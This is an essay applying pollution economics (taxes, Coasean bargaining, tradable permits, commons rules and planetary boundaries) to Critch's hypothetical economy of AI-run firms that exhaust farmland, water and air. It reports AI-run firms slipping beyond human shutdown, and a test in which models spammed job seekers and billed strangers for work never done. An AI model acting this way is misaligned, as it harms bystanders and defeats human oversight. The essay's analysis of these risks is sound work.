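# Keeping Earth habitable in an economy of AI-run firms: taxes, bargaining, permits and commons rules

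## The problem and the four remedies economists offer

The production web is a hypothetical economy in which AI-run firms trade mostly with one another and gradually use up the farmland, fresh water and air that people need. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make the decisions and do most of the work, whoever owns it on paper. The idea comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. None of the firms sets out to hurt anyone. The harm is a side effect of ordinary business, a kind of problem economists have studied for more than a century. They offer four main remedies: a tax on the harm, private bargaining between those who cause it and those who suffer it, a fixed number of tradable permits, and rules that the users of a shared resource make for themselves. All four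 were developed for human firms and human governments. It is an open question how well they would protect habitability, meaning the physical conditions people need to live, if AI systems ran the firms and people had little power over them.

### How the production web forms

In Critch's story, several companies sell a "management assistant", software that reads a firm's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that automate this way close deals faster, so the others fall behind, and soon every industry is under pressure to automate. The automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities then start to trade with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Together, these companies can keep operating with no input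 from companies outside the group.

People benefit from this for a long time. Goods get cheaper, and the workers who lose their jobs leave with generous payments. But human banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to their own digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Lawyers who want to sue the firms cannot show harm, because harm in competition law depends mainly on whether customers are worse off, and customers are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the firms' facilities and cannot shut them down. Eventually the world runs out of what Critch calls "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen.

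Critch tells the story four ways. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The fastest version takes little more than a year. The ending stays the same because competition to produce drives events in the same way whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". Shutting down or reforming one firm therefore achieves little, since a rival takes over its business. An effective remedy has to bind all the competitors at once, which is what economists' remedies for pollution try to do.

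In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story as a case in which no single group is accountable for the harm. They compare it to a "tragedy of the commons" and add a damaged climate to the list of losses.

This is a hypothesis, and people who have studied it disagree about how likely it is. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes that gives it some formal support. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot perfectly tell which ones. In every stable outcome, the fast multipliers take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the buyers' failure to tell the machines apart, so how well buyers can inspect machines matters a great deal.

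On the other side, one reviewer of Critch's essay, who makes every researcher they mentor read it, still thinks it portrays markets as too efficient, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Another thinks the essay distracts from the bigger danger, which is what individual AI systems are trying to do. A related objection is that firms whose AI systems really served their owners would not starve those owners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the wider family of stories in which people gradually lose control, points out that these stories assume uninterrupted AI progress. None of these objections rules the scenario out. Inefficient markets would mostly delay it, but the delay would matter a good deal in practice, since governments are slow too and would need the time.

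In late 2026 AI systems are much better at well-defined tasks than at running companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial from December 2026, three leading models ran fifteen real online businesses, made twelve sales in all and lost money on every business. The trial was short, and each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

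### Harms that fall on outsiders

Suppose a paper mill on a river does $150 of damage to people downstream with each tonne of paper it makes, because they catch fewer fish and pay more to clean their water. The mill's owners do not bear that cost, so they will keep producing as long as each tonne brings in any profit, even if it is only $20. The $150 is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it.

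AI systems already produce small externalities when someone gives them a narrow goal. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One collected about 780 email addresses from people looking for work and flooded them with messages, wasting the recipients' time and annoying them. Another billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though that is closer to fraud, which the law already covers.

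Suppose the mill also puts soot into the air of a town of 1,000 people. A filter would cost $20,000 a year, and clean air is worth $50 a year to each resident. Together they would gain $50,000, which is more than the filter costs. But no resident will spend $20,000 to gain $50, and each does best to let the others pay, because the air will be just as clean for someone who paid nothing. Clean air is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, and people left to themselves tend to buy too little of it.

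A fishery has a different difficulty. Fish in open water are hard to fence off, and every fish one boat lands is a fish the others cannot. That makes the fishery a common-pool resource. If anyone may use it without limit, economists speak of open access. Suppose a boat costs as much to run each week as two tonnes of fish will sell for, and that with *n* boats on the water each lands 12 − *n* tonnes. Measured in tonnes of fish, the weekly profit of the whole fleet is

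*n*(12 − *n*) − 2*n* = 10*n* − *n*²

which peaks at 25 tonnes with five boats. A sixth boat would land six tonnes for a cost of two, so its owner joins and gains four. The five boats already there lose one tonne each, so the fleet as a whole is worse off. Under open access boats keep arriving until each lands only the two tonnes that cover its costs. That happens at ten boats, when the profit has gone entirely, and the sum leaves out the damage to next year's stock.

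The atmosphere raises both difficulties. A stable climate is a public good, and the air's capacity to absorb waste is a common-pool resource, under open access wherever no rule limits emissions. Fishers who empty the sea ruin themselves, so they have a reason to agree on limits, but an AI-run firm in the production web that needs electricity and metal, and has no use for drinkable water or mild summers, can pollute the water, heat the climate and keep operating.

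Farmland fits the pattern less well. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which solar panels for machines earn more per hectare than crops do, so fields go over to panels and food runs short. Every landowner in that story could be selling voluntarily to the highest bidder. People go hungry because food prices rise, and economists do not usually treat a price rise as an externality that needs correcting, because sellers gain what buyers lose. A tax set equal to the external harm might therefore be close to zero. A fixed limit on how much farmland may change use would still work, since it requires only deciding how much land to keep.

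### The four remedies

The English economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing harmful side effects in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax on each unit of a harmful activity equals the harm that unit does to others. With a tax of $150 a tonne, the mill would make only the paper that earns it more than $150 a tonne before tax. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if rights are clear and negotiating is easy, the two sides can reach an efficient private bargain whoever holds the right to begin with. This is called Coasean bargaining. The legal starting point, such as a right to pollute or a right to clean water, is called the entitlement.

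The Canadian economist John Dales proposed in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968) that a government should decide how much waste a body of water can take and sell rights to discharge that amount. Economists now use the name cap-and-trade for any scheme that fixes the total harm allowed and divides it into permits that firms can buy and sell. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, worked more from cases than from theory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described fishers, herders and farmers who had looked after shared waters and pastures for generations under their own rules, and others who had failed. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common.

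Each remedy takes certain things for granted.

| | Pigouvian tax | Coasean bargaining | Cap-and-trade | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Pigou, 1920 | Coase, 1960 | Dales, 1968 | Ostrom, 1990 |
| What it does | Charges firms for the harm they do | Lets the two sides pay each other to change what happens | Fixes the total harm and lets firms trade shares of it | Lets users set and police their own limits |
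| Courts | Can make firms pay | Uphold the entitlement and the deal | Punish harm without a permit | Leave the users' rules standing |
| Wealth | Firms mind losing money | Whoever has to pay can afford to | Firms mind the price of permits | Users depend on the resource for a living |
| Numbers | Any number of firms and victims | Few parties, who can negotiate cheaply | Enough firms to make a market | A known group whose members can watch one another |
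| Shared interests | None between firms and victims | Each side has something the other wants | None between firms and victims | Everyone wants the resource to last |

The tax and the permits can work even if firms don't care about the river, which looks like an advantage when AI systems run the firms. But both remedies need a government that is able and willing to enforce the rules. Bargaining and users' rules depend less on the government and more on the parties. Bargaining requires people to have money or something else to trade. Users' rules require the firms to have some stake of their own in clean air or fresh water, which they lack in Critch's story.

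The victims' wealth also affects the tax, because officials often estimate harm by asking what victims would pay to avoid it, and poor people can pay little. If wages collapse while AI-run firms prosper, officials can estimate less harm from the same poisoned river and set a lower tax. They can choose to correct for this by giving more weight to poor people's losses.

### Three cases of human leverage

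All of these assumptions are about human leverage, meaning people's ability to make firms comply through force, law, ownership or trade. This leverage can be high, reduced or low.

Leverage is high when people own the firms and can shut them down. One small example is a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that their legal employer is Andon Labs, the human-run company behind the shop, which guarantees their pay. When Andon Labs opened a café in Sweden, the labour authorities examined it closely, and it passed. Someone with a tax bill or a court order for a business like this knows where to deliver it, and the people who receive it can shut the business down.

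Governments have less leverage over AI-run firms when they depend on them for output and revenue, even if they can still compel the firms to obey. Suppose a country draws most of its budget from taxes on these firms, and a minister must decide whether to close a group of their plants that is poisoning a river. She has the legal power and the police to do it, but closing the plants would leave her unable to pay pensions. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments with oil states, which live on rents and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The comparison is rougher than the paper suggests, since some oil states spend heavily to keep their citizens content, but the weaker incentive is real. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper in favour of giving AI agents a corporate form, is more hopeful. It expects that people will still vote,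 choose representatives and regulate even if AI companies come to control much of the economy. The two papers differ over whether votes keep their force once the state no longer needs the voters' work or taxes, and the minister's decision depends on the answer.

People have little leverage when they can neither compel the firms nor offer them much. Critch and Tsimerman's story ends with people in this position. Robots have become the main producers and consumers, and people are a minority of both the electorate and the market. Pollution that is toxic to humans rises in some regions because it does the machines no harm, and protests change nothing. A pollution tax could then be law with nobody able to collect it.

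A remedy that works well in the first case may therefore be useless in the third, and each step in applying a remedy, from setting a limit to punishing a firm that breaks it, needs testing against all three. One case can also lead to the next. In Critch's story, human boards are in charge of the firms at first, later governments could stop the firms only by fighting a civil war, and in the end no one can stop them. A tax or cap that people adopt while they have a lot of leverage would have to keep working after they have lost much of it.

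## Setting a physical limit on industrial harm

Taxing a harm, selling permits for it, bargaining over it or sharing it out all require first deciding what to measure and how much is too much. Regulators must count tonnes to tax the paper mill, and a fishery's members must count fish to set its rules. Physical units also avoid a problem with money estimates of harm, which shrink as the victims get poorer. The amount of arsenic that makes water unsafe to drink is the same for rich and poor.

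### What scientists already measure

The planetary boundaries framework, which dates from 2009, is the closest thing to an agreed list of limits. It covers nine processes that keep the Earth close to the conditions of the past 11,700 years, in which people developed farming and cities. For each process, scientists choose something measurable and set two thresholds. The boundary marks the end of the safe range, and the high-risk line marks where severe and lasting damage becomes likely.

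The latest assessment is Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The world has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Conditions are worsening for all seven, and four are in the high-risk zone, as Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

| Process | Measure | 2026 reading | Boundary | High-risk line |
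|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 426 | 350 | 450 |
| | Extra heating from human activity, watts per square metre | 3.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Living world | Share of plant growth that people take | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| | Extinctions per million species per year | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 165 | 62 | 82 |
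| | Phosphorus spread on cropland, million tonnes a year | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| New chemicals | Share released without adequate safety tests | Crossed, no figure | 0% | None set |
| Land | Share of original forest still standing | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Fresh water | Land with disturbed river flow | 22.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 22% | 12.4% | 50% |
| Ocean acidity | Saturation of a shell-building mineral (lower is worse) | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.75 |
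| Haze | Difference between the hemispheres | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ozone layer | Thickness in Dobson units (lower is worse) | 286 | 277 | 263 |

The readings come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site that uses the assessment's data. The lines for climate, haze and ozone come from the same group's *A Living Field Guide* (2026). The other lines come from the previous edition, PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), and may have changed slightly since.

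Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of disaster but does not make it certain. The Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, quoted by Thompson (2026) in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, compares it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, so the boundaries are set cautiously.

The planetary boundaries suit this purpose fairly well because they describe the conditions in which people are known to thrive, but a government could not simply copy them into law. A worldwide average can hide a regional disaster. Haze is within its global boundary, yet over South Asia it measures 0.32 against a proposed regional limit of 0.25, and it is weakening the monsoon. Some of the measures are also reliable only if the economy is run for people. If AI-run firms covered half the world's fields with solar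 panels, farmers would use less fertiliser and the nutrient readings would improve while people starved.

A boundary on the amount of a pollutant in the air must also become a limit on how much firms emit. This is fairly simple for carbon dioxide, because the gas lasts for centuries and warming depends more on total emissions than on their timing. From the start of 2026, the world could emit about 130 billion tonnes and keep an even chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C. Emissions in 2025 were about 43 billion tonnes, according to projections in Forster, Walsh and colleagues' *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). At that rate, the budget would last about three years.

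### Choosing what to limit

A good quantity to limit is one that outsiders can measure without trusting the firms. How long the damage lasts also matters, because people can correct a mistake about soot in a few years but can hardly correct one about carbon dioxide. A limit is also easier for firms to accept if exceeding it would damage their machines.

| | How well can outsiders measure it? | How long does the damage last? | Would machines suffer? |
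|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Very well in the air, less well at the source | Centuries for carbon dioxide | Somewhat, through floods, storms and costlier cooling |
| Waste heat | Well, from fuel use | The heating stops with the source; the oceans cool over decades or longer | Yes, but they tolerate more heat than people |
| Fresh water | Well in rivers, poorly underground | Weeks for some rivers, centuries for some aquifers | Somewhat; chip factories need water but can desalinate it |
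| Farmland | Very well, by satellite | Years under panels, centuries if the soil is lost | No; they compete for the space |
| Toxic releases | Poorly, since thousands of new substances appear each year | Days to many generations | Mostly not |
| Oxygen | Very well | Thousands of years | Hardly; less oxygen means less rust |

Greenhouse gases are the strongest candidate for a single worldwide limit, though the total is measured much better than each source. Forster and colleagues estimate that carbon dioxide averaged 425.6 ± 0.4 parts per million in 2025. Their emissions estimates are uncertain by 8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 30% for methane and 60% for nitrous oxide. National inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the independent estimate of 56.3 billion. Most of the gap exists because governments take credit for forest growth that is classed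 as natural in the independent estimate, but they also report lower emissions from energy, industry, farming and waste. Forster and colleagues warn that funding decisions threaten the satellite and ocean measurements.

Toxic releases are the hardest to cap, because a cap has to list the substances it covers, and that list keeps growing. Requiring firms to show that a substance is safe before releasing it would work better than a fixed total, but someone independent would still have to check their claims. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) say in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that corporate secrecy already prevents precise estimates of AI's environmental harm, and they want independent checks to replace companies' own reports.

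Water needs a separate limit for each river basin, since a surplus in Canada doesn't help people in Rajasthan. Farmland needs a minimum area, which may be the easiest limit to police because satellites can monitor fields.

Oxygen is on Critch's list of what people could lose, but it probably needs no limit of its own. It makes up 20.9% of dry air and is falling by about four parts per million a year. At that rate it would take more than 3,000 years to reach 19.5%, the level below which air counts as oxygen-deficient under American workplace rules. Firms could speed up the decline by burning far more fuel, but that would add thousands of parts per million of carbon dioxide, so a carbon limit would stop them long before oxygen fell that low.

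### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including almost all the electricity a data centre draws. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over the Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square metres, that adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. The climate boundary for extra heating is one watt per square metre, and waste heat alone would reach it at about 510 terawatts. People already add 3.10 watts per square metre, mostly through greenhouse gases.

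Getting from 20 terawatts to 510 takes 4.7 doublings, since 20 × 2^4.7 ≈ 510. At 2.3% growth a year the time needed is

ln(510 / 20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 142 years

The starting figure is slightly too high because it includes power from sun, wind, water and wood. Without them it is nearer 17 terawatts, which makes the date about seven years later. The growth rate matters more. World energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year over the past half-century, and at exactly 2% the answer is 164 years.

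If energy use doubled every year, as it might in an economy where machines build more machines, the 4.7 doublings needed to reach 510 terawatts would take under five years. That is an extreme assumption. Solar power, one of the fastest-growing energy sources, has doubled its capacity about every three years, and at that pace energy use would take 14 years to reach 510 terawatts. Firms would also get more efficient. If output doubled every year while energy use per unit of output halved every three years, reaching that level would take seven years.

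Waste heat of one watt per square metre would warm the planet by perhaps 0.8 °C once the oceans caught up, which would not be a catastrophe by itself. Three more doublings would bring it to eight watts and the warming to about 6 °C. If energy use were doubling yearly, governments would have three years to react.

The heat that energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source of the energy as well as the amount. Coal, oil, gas, uranium and fusion fuel add heat because using them releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Fossil fuels do far more harm through their carbon dioxide than through this heat. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far traps 2.37 watts per square metre, or about 1,200 terawatts over the whole Earth, some sixty times the heat that people release directly. A separate limit on waste heat would therefore matter mainly in an economy that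 ran on fission or fusion.

Solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy that has already arrived from the sun. Sunlight that would have warmed a roof becomes electricity and then warms a computer. Panels on pale ground do add some heat, because they absorb more sunlight than the ground would. Suppose a square metre of desert receives 250 watts, averaged over day and night, and the sand reflects 35% of it. A panel that reflects 10% and delivers 50 watts of electricity absorbs about 60 watts more than the sand did. A nuclear reactor supplying the same 50 watts would release about 150 watts of heat, so the panel still adds less.

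Solar power also needs space. At 50 watts per square metre, generating 510 terawatts would take about ten million square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Canada or nearly two-thirds of the world's cropland. A limit on heat alone could lead firms to replace reactors with solar panels on farmland, so people would need to limit the use of farmland too.

### A proposed ceiling on heat

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will become the main constraint on AI in the coming decades. They expect AI to save energy at first by running factories, shipping and power grids better than people do. But they expect the AI-run economy to then expand, and its computing to eventually use more energy than AI had saved. They assume a fixed limit on the heat the Earth can shed, beyond which its ecosystems would collapse, and recommend keeping the world's total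 heat output at or below today's level.

The point about savings is good, because people often use more energy services when they become cheaper. The case for the ceiling is much weaker. Zhu and Zhu never give it a number, and they cite no climate research for their claim that the Earth's heat outlet is already "near maximum capacity". The outlet does not have a fixed size in the range that matters here, because a warmer planet radiates more heat. The danger is how hot the planet gets before it again radiates as much heat as it gains.

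Zhu and Zhu's proposed cap on waste heat is both too strict and too loose. Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, with no sign that it is near a limit. Yet most of it comes from coal, oil and gas, which firms could keep burning at the present rate forever without exceeding the cap. They also treat solar and wind power as safe without considering the colour of the ground or the land that panels and turbines occupy.

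### Why prices may give no warning

Market prices signal some kinds of scarcity. If firms buy up farmland, food prices rise, which encourages farmers to grow more. But hungry people without money hardly affect the price. Clean air has no price, and when pollution makes a place unpleasant, land there gets cheaper, which attracts more polluters.

The American economists William Baumol and David Bradford described a deeper problem in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972). The usual test for how much pollution to allow compares what one more unit earns with the harm it does. That works if each unit does at least as much harm as the one before. But once smoke from a power station has forced a laundry to close, more smoke does the laundry no further harm.

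Suppose a valley is worth $200 million to the people who live there. The plants can release up to 40 units of waste, and each unit earns them $4 million. Each of the first 20 units also does $10 million of damage, and by the 20th the valley is uninhabitable and everyone has died or left.

| Units released | Plants earn | Residents lose | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $80 million | $200 million | −$120 million |
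| 40 | $160 million | $200 million | −$40 million |

At 40 units of pollution, cutting one unit costs $4 million and helps nobody, so a tax equal to the harm done by the last unit would be zero. A regulator can see that no pollution is the better choice only by comparing the empty valley with the inhabited one.

A market in pollution rights can fail for the same reason, as the American economist David Starrett showed in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities* (1972). A farmer who can close the farm can lose no more than the farm is worth. No price balances supply and demand, because at any price above zero the farmer does best to sell unlimited rights to pollute the farm, and at a price of zero the polluters want rights that nobody will sell.

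Rapid growth makes this worse. If the plants double their capacity to 80 units, they earn $320 million, and even the full comparison favours emptying the valley. In principle the plants could buy everyone out and still profit, but whether they must depends on who holds the right. The $200 million also assumes that residents can move elsewhere, so it would not apply to the last habitable valley.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Environment through Technical Change* (Pham and Le, 2024) models an economy with clean and dirty industries in which AI improves exponentially and helps the clean industries three times as much. Even in this model, markets alone may not avert an environmental disaster, because AI also speeds up dirty production, but temporary government intervention can. The threefold advantage comes from a single earlier study, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

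A physical limit avoids the calculation that emptied the valley. People first decide that the valley will stay habitable, and firms then earn what they can within the limit. The drawback is that the limit may forbid production worth more in money than the valley. It also has to cover the total harm from all firms, because limits on individual firms achieve little if new firms keep arriving.

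## Deciding who holds the right, and whether bargaining can protect people

If governments cannot agree on a limit, the people a firm harms can still try to make a private deal with it. A price on each unit of waste could not save the valley that the plants had emptied, but a deal could, because the two sides can negotiate over the whole valley at once. The valley was worth $200 million to the residents and $160 million to the plants, so if the residents paid the plants $180 million to release no waste, both sides would be $20 million better off. As Medema (2020) recounts in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, economists gave this kind of answer to Starrett in the late 1970s, but it assumes that the residents have $180 million.

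### How the argument works

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, observes that harm runs in both directions. Smoke from a factory hurts the neighbours, and a ban on the smoke hurts the factory. The useful question is which harm is more serious, and under certain conditions the two sides will settle it themselves by bargaining.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the third steer adds $3 to his costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year for the rancher to keep only two, so keeping the third means turning down $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 on top of its other costs, so the herd is the same size under both laws and only who pays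 whom changes.

Bargaining works only if the law clearly defines who holds the right, since otherwise nobody knows who should pay. It must also cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find one another, agree on terms, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Someone must be able to enforce the contract. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) adds that each side must know what the other wants, and that the payments must not affect what either side is willing to offer.

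The economist George Stigler turned this into the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Medema splits it into two claims. The first is that if people are rational and bargaining is free, they will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The second is that the outcome will be the same whoever holds the right. This also requires that people's wealth does not limit how strongly they can express what they want, which is not true of people who need clean water and have little money.

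### Who keeps the water

Suppose a firm would gain 100 from a process that ruins a region's only water supply. The inhabitants own 10 between them and would not give up the water for any sum.

| | The firm holds the right to pollute | The inhabitants hold the right to clean water |
|---|---|---|
| They own 10 | They can offer 10 at most, the firm refuses, and the water is gone | No offer is high enough, so the water survives |
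| They own 200 | They pay between 100 and 200, and the water survives | No offer is high enough, so the water survives and they keep their 200 |

All four outcomes are efficient. When the inhabitants own 10 and the firm holds the right, the inhabitants lose their water, and no deal would leave both sides better off. So proving that bargaining is efficient does not protect them. In the top row, the law determines whether they keep their water, and in the bottom row it determines whether they have to spend at least half of what they own to keep it.

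Having 200 also protects the inhabitants only for a while. If they pay the first firm 100 for a permanent promise, a second firm with the same process can demand the other 100, and a third can ruin the water because the inhabitants have nothing left to pay it. If they hold the right themselves, they can refuse all three without paying.

The kind of right matters as well. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes rights that let the holder refuse any offer, rights that only entitle the holder to compensation, and rights that cannot be sold. In the cattle example, the rancher's herd may trample the crops as long as he pays for them. If the right to clean water worked like that, and a court valued the water at what the inhabitants' homes and land would sell for, the firm would pay 10, ruin the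 water and keep 90. A right to compensation is therefore too weak to protect a region's only water supply. A ban on selling is the safest rule, because hungry people may sell what their children will need.

Economists call the most that people would give to keep something their willingness to pay, and the least they would take to part with it their willingness to accept. The two figures are close for a bottle of mineral water but can be very far apart for the only river in a region, because willingness to pay can never exceed what people own, while willingness to accept has no upper limit. Medema lists several causes of the gap, including a lack of substitutes and people's attachment to what they already have. If an official asks the inhabitants what they would pay, the answer will be 10. If the official asks what they would accept, they will not name a figure, and that answer describes their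 situation more accurately.

The inhabitants would struggle to borrow the rest. A firm could borrow to make a profitable deal, since the deal would earn back more than the loan. Drinking water keeps people alive, but it produces no income to repay a loan unless those people can earn wages, and many could not in an economy where AI systems do most of the work.

Another reason to give the right to the inhabitants is that too much cleanup is far easier to undo than too much pollution. Real negotiators hide what they would accept. Medema reports a result by McKelvey and Page that bargaining under these conditions is inefficient and leans towards whoever holds the right, so there is too much pollution when polluters hold it and too much cleanup when victims do.

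### Threats

Coase noticed that the rancher might enlarge his herd to make the farmer pay him more to shrink it. He thought this would change the payment but not the final size of the herd. Other economists took the problem more seriously. Stanislaw Wellisz, as Medema recalls, joked in 1964 that the argument "opens up magnificent business prospects", because any activity that annoys someone enough becomes a source of income.

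Suppose the firm holds the right to pollute and its process would earn only 5. A payment of 6 would leave it better off than polluting, but if the inhabitants own 200 and the firm can convince them that it will otherwise pollute, it can ask for most of the 200. A firm with no use for the process could do the same.

Defenders of the theorem reply that if threats take no resources to make, the money only changes hands and the result is still efficient. Even then, the inhabitants lose their savings. Defenders also argue that competition among blackmailers would drive the price of blackmail towards zero, but competition does not lower the price when any single firm can ruin the water, because paying one firm does not protect the inhabitants from the next.

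### Victims who wait for one another

So far we have treated the inhabitants as a single party, but each of them would like the others to pay. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (working paper 1997, published 2000), Dixit and Olson point out that in a truly voluntary bargain, people first decide whether to take part, and then the participants negotiate.

Suppose clean air is worth $50 a year to each of the sooty town's 1,000 residents, and the filter costs $19,980. If everyone came to the meeting, each would pay about $20 and come out about $30 ahead. But each would do even better by staying home, because the other 999 would still buy the filter. People keep dropping out until 400 remain. If one more left, the other 399 wouldn't buy the filter, because it would be worth only $19,950 to them. Each of the 400 pays $49.95 and comes out five cents ahead. If going to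 the meeting takes ten cents' worth of time, nobody goes and the town doesn't buy the filter.

Dixit and Olson reach the same conclusion in a general model. Its outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small costs of taking part rule out the efficient one. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two parties reach efficient deals but that larger groups may not when people are free to stay out. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the two-stage game in a laboratory and found that waiting did damage, but less than the theory predicts.

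Even a group in which everyone turns up can fail to settle. Medema gives an example with two polluters, A and B, and a victim, C. In thousands of dollars, A and B can earn 15 by joining forces, A and C can earn 31, B and C can earn 36, and all three together can earn 40. When the polluters hold the right, a settlement lasts only if each pair gets at least what it could earn without the third party. Those three sums add up to

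15 + 31 + 36 = 82

which counts everyone twice. The settlement would need 41, and there is only 40 to share, so some pair can always do better by breaking away. This is not the usual case. If every set of payoffs were equally likely, according to a later calculation that Medema cites, bargaining would succeed five times out of six. It fails here because the polluters gain by combining, and AI-run firms that can merge or pool their operations cheaply might gain that way often.

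Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. The city council of Santa Maria, California, used coercion when people living near a cattle feedlot could not stand the smell. According to Deryugina and colleagues, the council taxed the residents and paid the owner to close. That solved the waiting problem, mainly because the council could tax.

### What people have achieved by bargaining

Bargaining between two parties works well in the laboratory. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player had the right to choose the outcome and the others could pay to change it. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person was in control, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. A refined version in 1985 reached 97%. Success fell when players had less information or shared control.

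Outside the laboratory, bargaining has succeeded under particular conditions. Vittel, a French mineral water company, needed farmers near its spring to use less fertiliser. It bought some farms and signed long contracts with 26 farmers, paying them a sum up front and then a yearly fee. Vittel had a valuable brand and could afford to pay. It also negotiated alone, so nobody on its side could hold back and leave others to pay.

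A French potash mine was dumping salt into the Rhine, which damaged farming and drinking water downstream. In 1972 four governments agreed to compensate the mine for dumping less. The Netherlands, which suffered the damage, paid 34% of the cost, and France paid 30%. At one point in the talks the Dutch recalled their ambassador.

In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after health worries about ash from its coal plant, and all 221 residents left. It paid them well above market value, but it would have had much less reason to pay if their lawyers hadn't been threatening to sue. The deal protected the residents by moving them away. In Coase's cattle example, the rancher may likewise find it cheaper to pay the farmer to stop farming. Paying people to leave is reasonable for one village or one field, but it can't protect the climate or the last region with drinkable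 water.

Elsewhere, bargaining failed. Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to pay for cuts in sulphur from smelters in north-western Russia, without success, partly because contracts in post-Soviet Russia were so hard to enforce. Other bargains failed because too many parties were involved. When four or five oil companies pumped from the same underground reservoir, they could agree on how to share it. Groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups agreed on nothing. A world of competing AI-run firms would have far more than twelve parties, so agreement would probably be at least as hard to reach.

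In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) accept that large groups rarely meet Coase's conditions, so they propose that a regulator imitate the bargain. Each firm would pay or receive money according to how far its behaviour was from the average. If the average firm released 10 tonnes and the price was $50 a tonne, a firm that released 12 would pay $100 and one that released 8 would receive $100. The price would change with a public measure of the result, such as total emissions. The payments would always add up to zero, and the regulator would not need firms' private information. But it would have to measure what each firm does and collect from those that owe, so it would need nearly as much authority as a tax collector.

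### Cheap bargaining by AI agents

Many of these failures come from the cost of bargaining, which AI could reduce. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines everyone with a personal AI agent that negotiates all day according to its owner's preferences. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a fee for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent pays or reroutes the truck. In another, a factory wants to pollute more, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

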